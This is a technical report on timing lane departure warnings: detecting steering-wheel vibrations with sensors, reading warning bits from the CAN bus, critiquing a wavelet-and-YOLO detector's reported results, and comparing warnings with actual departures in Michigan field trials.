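This works well for a tone but less well for a slow vibration, because the output of a narrow filter takes roughly one divided by the width of the band to build up. That is 1 / 7.6 = 0.13 s for a band 7.6 Hz wide, compared with 0.01 s for a band 100 Hz wide around a 1,000 Hz tone. Because the filter also runs backwards over the recording, its output begins to rise before the wheel moves. A low threshold therefore tends to put the start too early and a high one too late, by perhaps 0.07 s at worst. The error should be similar from run to run on one car with one setting,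 so a laboratory could measure and correct for it.

A weaker vibration crosses the same threshold later, or not at all. A bump or a row of raised markers can shake the wheel at a similar frequency, and this shaking can cross the threshold when there is no warning. Excluding the doubtful run, the average gap between request and detected vibration was about 10 cm on Botts' dots and 6 cm on painted lines. The car may have drifted faster in the runs on Botts' dots, but shaking from the markers could also have affected the detection.

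Medghalchi and Vogel argue that thresholds and frequency filters are inadequate for a mixed collection of recordings. Their vehicles had different steering wheels. The frequency of the vibration varied, and its strength varied between tests and even within a single warning. This is a good argument against using one threshold for all cars, but a weaker one against the US method, which tunes the filter to each car before testing. They give no error rates on their own recordings for a tuned filter, which is the baseline a learned detector has to beat.

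### Reading a warning from the vehicle bus

Control units on a CAN bus broadcast short messages called frames. Each frame has an identifier, which shows what kind of message it is, and usually up to eight bytes of data. The frame does not include the meaning of those bytes, so the reader needs a decoding table, often in a format called DBC, which lists where each signal sits in the message and how to convert it into physical units.

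CSS Electronics' *CAN DBC File Explained* gives an example from a truck. The frame has the identifier 0CF00400 and the data bytes FF FF FF 68 13 FF FF FF, all in hexadecimal (base 16). Interpreting these bytes requires the decoding table, which places engine speed in the fourth and fifth bytes, with the low byte first. The raw value is therefore 1368 in hexadecimal, or 4,968. Multiplying by the table's scale factor of 0.125 gives 621 revolutions per minute.

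For lane departure warnings, there is a public example from Mobileye, which makes camera-based driver assistance systems. Levy (2024), in *Mobileye 8 Standard Output Protocol v1.2*, documents the output of a system for fitting to existing vehicles. The warnings are in the message with identifier 0x700, where "0x" marks a hexadecimal number. Three bits of byte 4 (the fifth, because counting starts at zero) are relevant:

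| Bit | Name | Meaning when the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | L-LDW availability | Left warning disabled |
| 1 | L-LDW | Left warning active |
| 2 | R-LDW | Right warning active |

If that byte changes from 00000000 to 00000010, a left warning has started. A value of 00000001 means the left warning cannot sound, because the vehicle is too slow or the system's confidence in the lane markings is too low. The name "availability" suggests the opposite, so an analyst who relied on it would swap the periods when the system was working with those when it was off.

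The warning bit stays on for exactly five frames, however long the event lasts. The frames are roughly 27 to 110 ms apart, so the bit is on for about 0.14 to 0.55 s. The start of the signal can be used to time the warning, but its duration does not show how long the warning lasted.

The spacing of the frames also limits how accurately the start of a warning can be timed. If a warning begins just after one frame, the bit changes only in the next, up to 110 ms later. A CAN frame does not normally carry the time of the event, so the logger adds a time stamp when the frame arrives, and any earlier delay goes unrecorded. Position data can also arrive late. Racelogic's *ADAS CAN Outputs Lane Departure Warning* describes how to send measurements from one of its satellite-positioning units to another logger and lists the delay in its specifications. A laboratory that combines recordings from several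 devices has to correct for each delay before comparing times.

Most outsiders don't have a document like Levy's for the car they are testing. Carmakers usually keep their decoding tables confidential, and the tables differ between models. Even a correct table can go out of date, because over-the-air updates may change the system's parameters, as Levy warns. Medghalchi and Vogel note that accessing the bus takes time and special hardware.

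Enthusiasts work out some tables themselves by logging the traffic and looking for bits that change when something happens in the car. *BMW network overview*, by dzid26, contains one such table for BMWs, but it does not specify which bus carries which message. Because a gateway repeats some messages from one bus on another, a tester could record a delayed copy without knowing it. Someone who provokes warnings to see which bit changes may also find the bit for the dashboard symbol instead of the one for the vibration.

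A signal's name can be misleading even when the signal is documented. In the open signal catalogue published by Eclipse Leda, a vehicle software project, "IsWarning" indicates that the system registered a lane departure. By that definition, the signal could be true even if no alert reached the driver.

The bus is still useful as a second record, because an external sensor alone cannot show whether a warning was requested when a car fails to give one. If there was no request, the fault is probably in the lane tracking or the warning logic. If there was a request but the steering wheel did not vibrate, the fault occurred after the request.

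### How far the car moves during a timing error

An error in time becomes an error in position through the lateral speed:

position error = lateral speed × timing error

Medghalchi and Vogel's learned detector, which works on the torque signal, misplaced the start of the warning by up to 0.06 s in the examples they list. At 0.7 m/s, the fastest drift in Euro NCAP's road-edge test, the vehicle drifts 4.2 cm in that time. The protocol requires the position measurement to be accurate to 3 cm, so the timing can contribute more error than the positioning equipment. Keeping the timing's contribution within 3 cm at that speed requires a start time accurate to 0.043 s. At 0.2 m/s, a 0.06 s timing error corresponds to 1.2 cm.

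The table applies the conversion to each source. The figures for the microphone, light sensor and accelerometer are estimates based on the equipment and filters described above.

| Source | Who can obtain it | Timing error | Position error at 0.7 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's report | Any tester | About 0.5 s late | 35 cm |
| Microphone | Any tester | About 0.01 s | 0.7 cm |
| Light sensor | Any tester | Up to 0.02 s | 1.4 cm |
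| Accelerometer on the wheel | Any tester | Up to 0.07 s | 5 cm |
| Torque sensor with learned detector | A tester with an instrumented steering column | Up to 0.06 s in listed examples | 4.2 cm |
| Warning request on the bus | The carmaker, or a tester with the decoding table | At least 0.12 s before the vibration, on average, in the Fusion | At least 8 cm |

Suppose the limit is 10 cm past the edge and a recording shows the tyre at 7 cm when the steering wheel began to vibrate. The car seems to pass. But if the detected start was 0.06 s too early, the tyre had moved another 4.2 cm by the true start, to 11.2 cm, and the car should have failed. A further 3 cm of position error in the same direction would put the tyre at 14.2 cm. In the worst case the two errors add up to 7.2 cm, so any reading between 2.8 and 17.2 cm could be either a pass or a fail. If the errors are independent, a more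 typical combined error is √(4.2² + 3²), or about 5.2 cm.

If the warning's start time is estimated too late, a car that warned in time can fail the test, and the manufacturer will have every reason to contest the result. Nobody involved in the test has the same incentive to look for the opposite error, which can pass a car that warned too late.

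## Training a detector to find warnings in steering signals

Medghalchi and Vogel trained image-recognition software to find the start and end of each vibration warning in the noisy torque signal from the steering column.

Ruhr University Bochum lists Medghalchi as an external doctoral student in Volkswagen's vehicle safety testing department, where such a tool would clearly be useful. The bibliography *Bahareh Medghalchi* lists a 2024 version in the journal *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* and nothing later. No other group appears to have repeated the work on lane departure warnings, and the recordings are confidential, so outsiders can't rerun it on the same data. The figures below come from the October 2023 version, and the journal version may differ.

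### Thresholds, outliers and sliding windows

Medghalchi and Vogel ruled out a fixed threshold because the vibration varied too much in strength. They also saw problems with other common methods. Software that looks for outliers doesn't need a definition of a warning in advance, but it flags whatever is unusual in a recording, which may be a hard turn of the wheel rather than a warning.

Much of the earlier work on event detection applies a classifier to a sliding window. The software cuts the recording into pieces of equal length, and the classifier decides whether each piece contains the event. If each piece starts 0.25 s after the one before, a warning will usually begin between two of these starting times. A car drifting at 0.7 m/s moves 17.5 cm in 0.25 s, which is more than the 10 cm that Euro NCAP allows past a road edge.

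The objection is sound for coarse steps but weaker for fine ones, because a step of 0.02 s reduces the drift per step to 1.4 cm. A 40 s recording then needs about 2,000 windows. Medghalchi and Vogel also object to the amount of computation windowing requires, but this matters little for a tool that runs after the test. A harder problem is that a window spanning the start of the vibration contains only some of it, and somebody has to decide how much is enough to count as a warning.

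Labelling every time step as event or no event avoids windows, but *Event Detection in Time Series* (2023) argues that this works poorly when events are rare. The paper proposes regression instead, in which the network predicts a continuous quantity.

Medghalchi and Vogel's solution was to turn the torque signal into a picture and then apply an object detector, which draws a box around each thing it recognises. The edges of the box can fall anywhere in the picture.

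### Turning torque into a picture

A vibration warning shakes the steering wheel quickly and regularly for about a second, whereas ordinary steering is slower and less regular. The two overlap in the raw signal but are separate in a plot of how strongly the wheel shakes at each frequency over time.

The continuous wavelet transform does this by comparing the recording with a short burst of waves, called a wavelet. Medghalchi and Vogel use the Gabor wavelet, which swells and fades along a bell-shaped curve:

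ψ(t) = exp(jω₀t) · exp(−t²/2)

The first factor is the wave itself, with frequency ω₀ (j is the square root of −1), and the second makes it fade on both sides. For a torque signal f(t), the transform is:

CWT(a, b) = (1/√a) ∫ f(t) · ψ((t − b)/a) dt

Here b is the time at which the wavelet is centred and a is how far it is stretched, so the wavelet oscillates at ω₀/(2πa) cycles per second. If the torque oscillates at the same rate around b, the product adds up to a result with a large magnitude. Otherwise, the positive and negative parts of the product mostly cancel.

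The paper gives no value for ω₀, but 6 is a common choice. With that value, looking for a vibration at 10 Hz requires a to be 6/(2π × 10), or about 0.095 s, and nearly all of the wavelet lies within 0.2 s of its centre. A wavelet centred shortly before the vibration begins already overlaps it, so the vibration starts to appear in the picture slightly before it begins in the wheel.

A scalogram is an image that shows the magnitudes as colours, with time running from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. Medghalchi and Vogel use 102.4 pixels for each second of recording, so warnings of equal length are equally wide in every image.

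The warnings were hardly visible in the unprocessed scalograms. Medghalchi and Vogel inspected the magnitudes where they knew the wheel had vibrated, and chose a lower limit C₁ and an upper limit C₂ that enclosed them. Their filter sets everything below C₁ to zero, which appears as white, and reduces everything above C₂ to C₂. With limits of 2 and 5, for example, a magnitude of 1.4 would become 0, 3.1 would stay the same and 9 would become 5. After filtering, a warning stands out as a small, elongated shape that they describe as worm-like. Strong steering movements also remain visible, at the top of the colour scale, and the detector has to distinguish them from warnings by their shape.

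The filter uses a fixed threshold, C₁, although the method's main claimed advantage is that it doesn't depend on one. If a new car vibrates its wheel so gently that the magnitudes stay below C₁, the filter erases the warning before it reaches the detector. The choice of limits may also leak information, because Medghalchi and Vogel wanted them to cover every warning and do not restrict the inspection to training recordings.

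*Time-frequency localization of bird calls in dense soundscapes* (2026) describes another way to clean up such an image, which is to clip its values at the 1st and 99.8th percentiles. Calculating the percentiles separately for each recording would adjust for a weaker signal, but it might also amplify the background in a recording with no warning.

### Finding the warning in the picture

The object detector is version 5 of YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", a family of networks that find all the objects in an image in one pass. YOLO divides the image into a grid of S × S cells. As *Detection and Classification of Cetacean Echolocation Clicks using Image-based Object Detection Methods* (2026) explains for recordings of whales and dolphins, each cell is responsible for the objects in its own region. For each cell, the network predicts B boxes, and its full output has the size:

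S × S × [B × (4 + 1 + C)]

The network outputs four numbers for each box's position and dimensions, one for its confidence that the box contains an object, and C for the probabilities of the C object classes. With a single class (a warning), each box takes six numbers. A 20 × 20 grid with three boxes per cell would produce 1,200 boxes, nearly all with a confidence close to zero.

The software discards boxes below a chosen confidence threshold. Several of the remaining boxes may surround the same warning, so it keeps the most confident one and removes those that overlap it heavily. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal height running from 9.70 to 10.38 s and from 9.75 to 10.40 s share 0.63 s out of 0.70 s, an overlap of 0.9, so the software would keep only the more confident one.

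The last step converts pixels back to seconds. In one of the paper's examples, the detected box had its left edge at pixel 993 and its right edge at pixel 1,063, which corresponds to a vibration from 9.70 to 10.38 s. In the reference signal, the vibration lasted from 9.67 to 10.34 s.

A network of this kind has millions of adjustable values, far too many to set from a few hundred warnings. Medghalchi and Vogel therefore started from versions that others had already trained on COCO, a set of over 300,000 images covering 80 categories of object, and trained them further on scalograms for 150 passes through the data. Training on photographs can help with torque signals because the early layers of such networks mostly respond to edges and simple shapes, which scalograms also contain. The bird-call study found that YOLO did better on coloured spectrograms than on grey ones, possibly because the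 colours were closer to those in COCO.

### Doing without the picture

Medghalchi and Vogel list adapting object detection to time series as a contribution of their work, and write that they know of no comparable workflow in signal processing. The general idea dates back at least to 2018, when *DOSED* described a detector for brief events in recordings of brain activity during sleep, inspired by YOLO and a similar network called SSD. The combination of wavelet image, magnitude filter and YOLO may still have been new in 2023.

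DOSED starts from "default events" of a set duration and adjusts them to fit the signal. The default duration was easy to set for events that average 1 s but took more care for arousals, which can last 10 s. Steering-wheel warnings last about a second, so their default should also be easy to set. DOSED can also search a ten-hour recording in which most of the signal contains no events. Such a recording resembles a long road drive more closely than a track run does.

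*Multi-task deep-learning for sleep event detection and stage classification* (2025) removes the vertical dimension. It divides the recording into S slices instead of S × S cells and predicts a confidence, a centre, a width and the class probabilities for each candidate event. With one class, that makes four numbers per event, compared with six for YOLO. This suits lane departure warnings because a tester needs the start time but not the top and bottom of a box.

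Converting the steering signal to an image may still be worthwhile. *Spectrogram-Based Joint Detection, Localization, and Classification of Events in Continuously Recorded IBR Waveforms* (2026) compared time-frequency images with raw waveforms as input, using electrical recordings from generators that feed the grid through power electronics. The images gave substantially better detection and timing, particularly at finer resolutions. The disturbances were synthetic and the network was not YOLO, so the result is only weak evidence about steering torque. Images also allow the detector to start from a network pretrained on photographs, which helps a lot with so few warnings to learn from.

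Others have since applied nearly the same method to other problems. *CWT-Enhanced Vibration Sensing With Time-Frequency Region Localization Using YOLO* (2025) uses wavelet images and later YOLO versions to find faults in machine bearings. Such studies make it more plausible that the method can find short vibrations in general, but they don't test it on a steering wheel.

### The recordings and the reference

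Medghalchi and Vogel had recordings from 518 lane support tests with 304 warnings in total, so at least 214 tests had no warning. They cut the scalograms into strips of at most 4,000 pixels (about 40 s) and discarded strips without a vibration. They then randomly assigned 55% of the data to training, 15% to tuning and 30% to the final check. If the warnings were divided in the same proportions, about 167 went to training, 46 to tuning and 91 to the final check.

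Discarding the empty strips makes the task easier. If the final check also left them out, the detector had few chances to mistake ordinary driving for a warning, and its precision would be lower on complete recordings. Cutting at fixed intervals can also split a warning. With a cut every 40 s, this would happen to nearly 3% of warnings that last 1.1 s. The bird-call study overlaps its 6 s windows by 1 s to guard against this.

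Medghalchi and Vogel used the steering-angle signal from the bus only as ground truth during development. They write that Euro NCAP's assessment relies on external sensors, so the finished tool had to work without the bus recordings.

Using a second sensor as the reference is one of the study's strengths, because a warning that is invisible in the torque signal can still show up in the steering angle and be counted as a miss. In the bearing study, the candidate boxes came from thresholding the same images that the detector would later search, and people then checked and refined them, so a fault that left no trace in the image could not have been labeled.

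Medghalchi and Vogel used the steering angle to decide which shapes in the scalogram were warnings, but the training boxes were drawn around those shapes by hand. The network therefore learned where the coloured shape begins, which may not be when the wheel begins to shake. In one recording, the detector marked a vibration from 20.49 to 20.77 s for which the bus signal had no clear boundary, so whether it counts as a hit or a false detection is a matter of judgement.

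### 303 warnings out of 304

Medghalchi and Vogel trained the nano (4 MB), small (14 MB) and medium (41 MB) versions of YOLOv5 and evaluated each at three confidence thresholds. The precision and recall in the table are their published figures. The last two columns are reconstructed and give the whole numbers that reproduce those figures if there were 304 warnings.

| Confidence threshold | Model | Precision | Recall | Missed warnings | False detections |
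|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Nano | 0.977 | 0.980 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.40 | Small | 0.974 | 0.990 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.40 | Medium | 0.974 | 0.997 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.60 | Nano | 0.980 | 0.970 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.60 | Small | 0.983 | 0.967 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.60 | Medium | 0.990 | 0.997 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.75 | Nano | 0.986 | 0.961 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.75 | Small | 0.993 | 0.964 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.75 | Medium | 0.990 | 0.993 | 2 | 3 |

Raising the threshold generally reduces false detections but increases misses. As the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.75, the small model's false detections fall from 8 to 2 and its misses rise from 3 to 11. The medium model at a threshold of 0.60 has the best balance, with 3 false detections and 1 miss.

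Medghalchi and Vogel present these as results on new recordings, which would make them excellent, but the recalls don't fit a test on the 30% of the data they held back. That portion should contain about 91 warnings. Finding 90 of 91 gives a recall of 0.989, and finding all of them gives 1, so no result on 91 warnings can round to the reported 0.997, which requires at least 286 warnings. Of all possible totals up to 570, only 304 and 305 can produce all nine recalls in the table, and 304 is the size of the entire dataset.

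The table therefore seems to cover every warning, including the 70% or so that Medghalchi and Vogel used for training and tuning. There are innocent explanations for this. They might have repeated the split several times and pooled the held-out results, although they describe only one split. Or they might have trained on 55% of the data and then scored all of it. In that case the medium model did very well, missing at most one of the roughly 91 warnings that were new to it. But if they retrained on all the data before scoring, the table doesn't measure performance on new recordings. It is unclear from the paper which of these they did, so the table can't be used to establish how the detector performs on unseen data.

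The paper's conclusion reports a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.96, which do not appear together anywhere in the table. A recall of 0.96 is at least possible with 91 warnings, if the detector found 87 and missed 4. The conclusion's figures may therefore be the real held-out results. The miss rate would then be around 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 11%, compared with 0.3% for the best row of the table. A laboratory planning to use the method would be wise to assume the lower precision and recall given in the conclusion.

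The accuracy figures also don't fit the number of tests. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, including "true negatives", which Medghalchi and Vogel define as tests with no warning and no detection. Reproducing their nine accuracy figures requires between 1,073 and 1,083 true negatives, but there were only 518 tests. They may have counted strips of recording instead, but they write that they discarded the strips without a vibration.

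### Starts that come out early

In the examples Medghalchi and Vogel list, the detector misplaces the start of a warning by up to 0.06 s and the end by up to 0.07 s. They chose these examples, some because a person would find the warning hard to see, so the largest error among all 304 could be greater.

They report most errors as a percentage of the warning's length, generally below 10%. A percentage isn't much help to a tester, because the car drifts just as far during a 0.06 s error whether the warning lasts 0.5 s or 2 s.

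The direction of the errors matters more. In 14 of the 19 listed starts, the detector is early. One event appears twice, and without the duplicate it is 14 of 18. Some of the printed errors are in the wrong rows, but recalculating them from the listed intervals reveals a pattern that Medghalchi and Vogel do not discuss:

| Length of warning on the bus | Number of warnings | Average error at the start | Average error at the end |
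|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 to 0.68 s | 11 | 0.01 s early | 0.01 s early |
| 1.06 to 1.17 s | 7 | 0.05 s early | 0.03 s late |

The detector starts all seven of the longer warnings too early and, on average, ends them too late. This is more likely to be because its boxes are too wide than because of a delay on the bus. The wavelet spreads the vibration a little in both directions, and the people who drew the training boxes included all of that spread. A delay on the bus would make the reference late, so a correct detector would appear to end the warnings early as well as start them early.

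Marking the start of a warning 0.05 s too early makes the car's result look 3.5 cm better than it is at a lateral speed of 0.7 m/s. Subtracting the average error of about 0.03 s from every result would correct longer warnings too little and shorter ones too much, so a laboratory would have to measure the bias separately for each car's warning.

The width of the images may contribute to the error. By default, YOLOv5 shrinks an image to 640 pixels on its longer side, and Medghalchi and Vogel do not state what size they used. If they kept the default, each pixel of a full 4,000-pixel strip would cover 0.06 s after shrinking. The network can place an edge between two pixels, but a finer image would make that easier. The bird-call study cuts its recordings into 6 s windows that nearly fill a 1,024-pixel image, so each column covers about 0.006 s. Shorter windows would be easy to try on steering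 torque too.

### Frequencies that do not fit

Medghalchi and Vogel write that the warnings appeared at frequencies close to 0.1 Hz and, in some recordings, well below it. This can't be right for a vibration that lasts between 0.6 and 1.2 s. One cycle at 0.1 Hz takes 10 s, so a 0.7 s warning would complete 7% of a cycle, and the driver would feel a slow push. With ω₀ = 6, a wavelet at 0.1 Hz also extends about 19 s either side of its centre. This would spread the warning across most of a 40 s strip and make it impossible to locate the start to within 0.06 s.

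The detector found the start to within 0.06 s in the examples, so the timing is probably right and the frequencies wrong. A mix-up of units would explain the frequencies. If the axis is in cycles per sample and the recordings have 100 samples a second, 0.1 means 10 Hz, which is plausible for a shaking wheel. But the paper also gives a range of 0.0272 to 6.951 Hz for its wavelets, and the upper figure cannot be in cycles per sample, because a sampled signal can't represent more than half a cycle per sample. At least one of the two sets of numbers must be mislabelled.

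If the upper limit really was 6.951 Hz, the images would leave out a vibration like the 2013 Ford Fusion's, at about 19 Hz. The paper doesn't give the values of C₁ and C₂ either, so a laboratory repeating the work would have to find both the frequency band and the magnitude limits from its own recordings.

### Other cars and other vibrations

Medghalchi and Vogel claim that the type of vehicle, the measuring equipment and the driving conditions do not affect the detector's performance. This would be its main advantage over a filter tuned to each car, but it is their least supported claim. They do not report results by vehicle. They infer that the recordings came from various vehicles with different steering wheels because the range of steering angles varied widely, though different manoeuvres could have the same effect. The two distinct lengths of warning do suggest at least two warning designs.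 Even so, a random split will usually put recordings of the same car in both the training and test data. Testing the claim would require training the detector on some vehicle models and scoring it on another that was not in the training data.

The false detections are a reason to run that test. Other vibrations in the steering column sometimes produced the same worm-like shape in the scalogram, and in the examples Medghalchi and Vogel give, all three sizes of network classified it as a warning. Agreement between the three is therefore weak confirmation that a warning occurred, because they were trained on the same images and can make the same mistake.

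The misses varied more between models. The small model missed warnings that the medium or nano model found, and both the small and medium models missed one unusually shaped warning that the nano model, the smallest of the three, detected. Accepting a detection from either of two models would recover some misses but would also include both models' false detections.

Medghalchi and Vogel also expect trouble if strong steering vibrations coincide with a warning at the same frequency, since the two would merge in the image. They had not found this in their data and think the frequency patterns might still separate the two. Runs over raised lane markers, which also shake the wheel, would be a good test. A car that alerts its driver with a single tug on the wheel poses a different problem, because a detector trained on vibrations has no examples of a tug to learn from.

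The study gives reasonable evidence that the method can find steering-wheel vibration warnings in track-test recordings similar to those used to develop it. A laboratory with hundreds of runs to review could use the software to mark the likely warnings, then have a person check any start time close to the limit and every run in which the software found nothing.

The detector can find warnings but not lane departures, because the torque on the steering column does not show where the lane is. Each marked warning still has to be matched with the tyre's position, measured by separate equipment.

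## Comparing warnings with actual departures on the road

Each test-track run contains one planned drift, so testers know in advance what to look for. On an ordinary drive, the car may warn the driver and cross a line dozens of times each, and an analyst has to work out afterwards which warnings belong to which departures.

### Four possible outcomes

| | Tyre crosses the lane boundary | Tyre stays inside |
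|---|---|---|
| **Car warns** | Warned departure | Warning without a departure |
| **Car does not warn** | Unwarned departure | Neither |

A warned departure can look like a success even when the warning came too late to help or the driver was changing lanes on purpose without indicating. A warning without a departure may mean that the driver corrected in time or that the system misread a marking. An unwarned departure may be a dangerous drift or a signalled lane change.

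The last cell covers nearly all of the drive. It has no natural unit, because one analyst could count it in seconds and another in kilometres, and any score that includes it, such as accuracy, depends on that choice. Three measures avoid the problem:

- warnings per 100 km = 100 × warnings / kilometres driven
- share of departures left unwarned = unwarned departures / all departures
- share of warnings unwanted = warnings for deliberate crossings or for no real drift / all warnings

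Suppose a car covers 2,000 km and warns 160 times, or 8 times per 100 km. A tyre crosses the lane boundary in 100 of those cases and stays inside in the other 60. A tyre also crosses 25 times without a warning. The system therefore gives no warning for 25 of the 125 departures, or 20%.

The share of unwanted warnings is harder to calculate because the table doesn't show what the driver meant to do. A reviewer watches the video and finds that 30 of the 100 warned departures were lane changes without an indicator. Of the 60 warnings without a departure, 12 came from misread markings and 48 from real drifts that the driver corrected. The unwanted share is therefore (30 + 12)/160, or 26%. Counting every warning without a departure as unwanted would give 60/160, or 38%, even though most of those warnings were useful.

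Intent also affects the share of departures that had no warning. If 15 of the 25 unwarned departures were deliberate, then 10 of the 80 unintended departures had no warning, and the unwarned share falls from 20% to 12.5%.

An event detector's mistakes move cases from one cell to another. If the detector finds all 125 departures in the recordings but misses the warnings for 4 of them, it counts those 4 as unwarned. The unwarned share becomes 29/125, or 23%, although the warning system performed no differently.

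### When a warning prevents the departure

Counting every warning without a departure as a false alarm would penalise a system for its best results, the drifts that drivers corrected in time. By that measure, a system that warned only once the tyre was over the line would have no false alarms.

Nodine, Lam and colleagues (2011) used a definition with this weakness in *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) Light Vehicle Field Operational Test Independent Evaluation*. In the field test they evaluated, 108 drivers in southeast Michigan drove 16 specially equipped Honda Accords. They reviewed video of 11,308 cautionary drift warnings, which the car gave when it drifted towards an empty lane or a clear shoulder. They counted a warning as valid only if the car left its lane, whether or not the driver meant it to, and found 86% valid.

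Some of the other 14% of warnings may have gone to drivers who corrected in time. But the share of warnings without a lane excursion was 11% on dry roads, 31% on wet roads, 46% on roads with salt residue and 58% on snow or slush. Drivers are unlikely to correct a drift in time five times as often on snow as on dry roads, so camera errors probably explain much of the increase. In one error the evaluators describe, the camera mistook a stripe of snow between the tyre tracks for a lane marking.

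The car's lateral position can help separate the two explanations. In a real drift, the distance to the true lane edge shrinks before the warning and grows again afterwards. This pattern doesn't establish that the warning caused the correction, because drivers correct most drifts unaided. To estimate the warning's contribution, an analyst needs to know what happens when the system detects a similar drift but gives no warning.

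*Road Departure Crash Warning System Field Operational Test* (LeBlanc, Sayer and colleagues, 2006) describes an earlier Michigan trial that provided that comparison. Each of 78 drivers used one of 11 equipped cars for four weeks. During the first week, the system recorded when it would have warned but gave no alerts. It warned normally for the other three weeks.

Among drivers who did not go on to change lanes, the car was typically furthest out about 1 s after the alert. In this trial, the immediate effect of a real alert was mostly to bring drivers back about half a second sooner than after a silent one. They went just as far out, and LeBlanc and colleagues considered even the earlier return a statistically weak finding.

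The timing of the alerts helps to explain this. At the middle sensitivity setting, cautionary alerts using the standard threshold came on average with less than 1 cm left before the tyre reached the lane edge. Nearly half came after the tyre had crossed it, too late to prevent a departure.

The silent week always came first, so some of the difference could come from drivers getting used to an unfamiliar car. A trial could better rule this out by giving half the drivers their silent period last.

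### Why warnings and departures disagree

Several ordinary causes can put an event in an unexpected cell:

| Cause | What the comparison usually shows | What helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold set before the line | Warning without a departure | Position of the tyre when the warning starts |
| Driver corrects in time | Warning without a departure | Drift towards the edge, then steering back |
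| Lane change without indicator | Warned departure | Car settles in the next lane |
| Driver cuts a corner | Departure, with or without a warning | Road curvature and a smooth path across the inside line |
| Suppression | Unwarned departure | Indicator, brake and steering signals, or a recent warning |
| Speed below the function's limit | Unwarned departure | Speed at the crossing |
| Worn, wet or missing markings | Unwarned departure, or a warning for no real drift | Video of the road surface |

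Lane changes without an indicator account for a large share of warnings. LeBlanc and colleagues found that a lane change followed 60% of the cautionary alerts, which in their trial mostly concerned dashed lines, and 15% of the more urgent alerts. Nodine and colleagues classified 59% of the cautionary warnings on freeways and 34% of those on other roads as intentional excursions, which included swerves round obstacles.

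Whether such a warning is unwanted is partly a matter of opinion. It gives the driver no new information about the car's position, but it may remind them to indicate. Drivers in LeBlanc and colleagues' trial rated 75% of the lane departure alerts they reviewed as useful.

Corner cutting is harder to classify. A driver who lets the inside tyre cross the line on an empty bend has departed from the lane by any geometric definition, but may have done so on purpose. A sleepy driver could follow a similar path. An analyst can't distinguish the two from the vehicle's position or indicator use, because drivers rarely signal before cutting a corner. The analyst also needs a view of the driver or a learned classification of intent.

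Suppressing warnings can hide a failure to warn, because the system is working as designed. In the 2006 trial, the system withheld warnings while the driver was indicating or braking and for 5 s afterwards. It also gave no warnings below 40 km/h and generally none on local roads. A driver who brakes, nods off and leaves the lane 4 s later gets no warning. The analyst should report this as an unwarned departure even if the system met its specification. The same applies if the driver has switched the function off, so the recording must include the switch position.

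### How often a warning was possible

A lane departure warning system is available when it can warn if the car starts to drift. LeBlanc and colleagues say availability is perhaps the most important influence on whether drivers find such a system useful and acceptable. Their system was available on both sides for 47% of the time the cars spent above 40 km/h. For another 7 to 10% of the time, the system had found the lane edge, but indicator or brake use suppressed its warnings.

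| Driving condition | Time available on both sides |
|---|---|
| Major rural roads, excluding freeways | 70% |
| Minor rural roads | 51% |
| Major urban roads, excluding freeways | 38% |
| Minor urban roads | 32% |
| Low sun almost straight ahead | 24% |

Availability was over 75% on freeways. Overall, it was slightly higher at night than by day (48% against 46%), possibly because reflective paint stands out against a dark road. It dropped in the Michigan winter, when there was snow and salt on the roads.

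These figures come from a prototype camera system used in 2004 and 2005, so they are a poor guide to how often a new car's system is available. They do show how much the share of departures without a warning depends on which driving an analyst includes. Suppose a system is available for half of all departures and warns of 95% of those. Drivers get no warning for 5% of departures while the system is available, and for 52.5% (1 − 0.5 × 0.95) over the whole drive. A manufacturer could truthfully publish the 5% figure even though drivers would experience the 52.5% rate.

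NHTSA's road trials of two camera systems directly measured the share of lane departures that drew a warning over whole drives. Barickman and colleagues had an experimenter repeatedly leave the lane on purpose over 12 drives. The factory-fitted system warned of 1,573 out of 1,863 departures, missing 15.6%. The aftermarket system missed 19.6%. Both systems had issued correctly timed warnings on a straight test track and passed the false alarm test.

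Most of the factory-fitted system's misses occurred on one stretch of road, where it warned of only 277 of 520 departures (53%), compared with 96.5% everywhere else. The aftermarket system did better on that stretch than on any other. The experimenters thought the markings looked average or better on every stretch, so they could not explain the difference.

An average over a route can hide a local fault, and a person's judgement of the lane markings may not predict whether a camera detects them. An alert experimenter made every departure, so the trial, like the track tests, could not show how the systems respond to a drowsy driver.

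### What changed when ordinary drivers got warnings

The two Michigan field tests recorded far more natural driving. LeBlanc and colleagues' drivers covered 133,000 km. Nodine and colleagues' drivers covered 343,000 km, spending 12 days with the warnings off and 28 days with them on. In the table, "silent" is the period without alerts to the driver:

| Test and measure | Silent, per 100 km | Active, per 100 km | Change |
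|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 report: all lane departure alerts | 8.1 | 6.6 | −19% |
| 2006 report: cautionary alerts | 3.3 | 2.5 | −26% |
| 2006 report: urgent alerts | 4.8 | 4.1 | −14% |
| 2006 report: tyre within 10 cm of the edge or beyond it, first week against fourth | 15 | 7.5 | −50% |
| Later test: lane departures | 9.1 | 4.7 | −48% |

The figures in the last row are converted from a U.S. Department of Transportation summary, which gives 14.6 departures per 100 miles without the system and 7.6 with it.

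A driver who starts using the indicator for every lane change gets fewer warnings even if their lane keeping is as poor as before. LeBlanc and colleagues attribute the fall in cautionary alerts mainly to drivers indicating more often. By the fourth week, the share of lane changes without an indicator had fallen by 43% on freeways. The fall in urgent alerts was not statistically significant.

The warning rate also depended on a sensitivity setting that drivers could change. It was 6.0 alerts per 100 miles at the least sensitive of the five settings and 20.5 at the most sensitive. Drivers who disliked alerts may have chosen the low setting, so the setting itself may not explain the whole difference. Still, a warning rate means little unless the analyst also reports the setting.

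The evidence on lane keeping is more direct because it concerns the car's position. LeBlanc and colleagues looked at stretches of at least 20 s in which the driver was evidently trying to stay in lane. With warnings on, the car's position varied 9% less on freeways and 12% less on other roads. Time spent within 10 cm of the lane edge or beyond it fell by 63%.

The researchers describe that result as suggestive because they chose their hypotheses after looking at the data and did not adjust the statistical tests for this. Only 41 of 71 drivers reduced their time near or over the edge. The cars also warned drivers who approached curves too fast, and the later trial added warnings for rear-end and lane-change crashes, so lane departure warnings may not account for the whole improvement in either trial.

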